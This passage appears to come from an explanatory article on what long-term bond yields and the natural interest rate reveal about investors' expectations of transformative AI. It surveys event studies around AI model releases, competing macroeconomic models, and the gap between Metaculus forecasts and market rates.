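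Long-term US yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, a movement this large had about a 4% probability of arising by chance from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. For 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%.

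They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell mainly around the first group, where a fall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. Dropping any single release made little difference, but with so few dates, dropping some combinations of two or three removed the statistical significance.

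Investors therefore seem to react to AI news, which weakens the objection that bond traders never think about AI. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI progress should raise rates, because it should make people expect either faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. But yields moved in the opposite direction.

In a simple version of the model, each release would have lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. Both totals are surprisingly large. For the second, investors would have had to start with an estimate of nearly 3% a year, unless they raised it again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and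 discuss several alternatives.

One alternative depends on who benefits from AI. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would not matter much, because asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the rich, and the rich would want to spend in advance. An abstract by the economist Caleb Maresca, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model with the opposite result, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The gains go to people who hold risky assets, while those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had found that interest rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived, because households would compete for the wealth that would give them control of AI labour.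 Changing the assumptions about who gains can evidently reverse the prediction.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, suggests that AI makes government debt safer because tax revenue increases much more than public spending when growth rises. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Greater safety also seems unable to offset the effect of a very large expected boom on yields, because it can remove only the part of the yield that compensates investors for risk.

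The type of model may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Who receives the profits could explain this difference, although the number of releases is small.

### The gap between forecasts and rates in 2026

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote about them. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and some economists attribute the rise to AI.

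Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether the natural rate rose because investors began to expect transformative AI. They added up the changes in four daily estimates of the rate over the three days around each major AI release. If AI news were behind the rise, these changes should add up to a large part of it, but they added up to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news from central-bank meetings accounted for none of it. Investors may have learned about AI on other days, so the test cannot rule out that expectations about AI contributed to the rise, but it provides no evidence that they did.

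Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has modestly raised his long-term estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI will hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce, which would allow lower rates.

Forecasts of AI have moved much further than interest rates. When Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, surveys of AI researchers gave median dates of around 2060 for AI that outperforms humans at every task, and those dates were compatible with low rates. But Andrews and Farboodi report that the probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95% on Metaculus since autumn 2023. If human-level AI meant growth of 30% a year, long-term rates would rise by well over 6.5 points under the model. In the Mercatus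 Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

The two sets of expectations may be compatible. An investor can believe that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 and that regulation, slow construction or a shortage of energy will keep growth to 4%. Metaculus has a question on when world output will grow by more than 30% in a year, which is more relevant to the interest-rate argument, but only 144 people had answered it by June 2026. More than 1,900 had answered the question that Andrews and Farboodi used to classify releases.

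The gap is good evidence that most bond investors do not expect AI to make them several times richer within a decade, unless something like Maresca's 2026 model is correct. How much it should change anyone's forecast of AI depends on how likely investors would be to recognise that transformative AI was coming. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten years, and a 5% chance that rates would be high for other reasons if it were not coming. If they think there is a 30% chance that investors would have recognised its approach and pushed rates up, today's low rates should reduce their estimate to about 42%. If they put that chance at 90%, their estimate should fall to about 10%.
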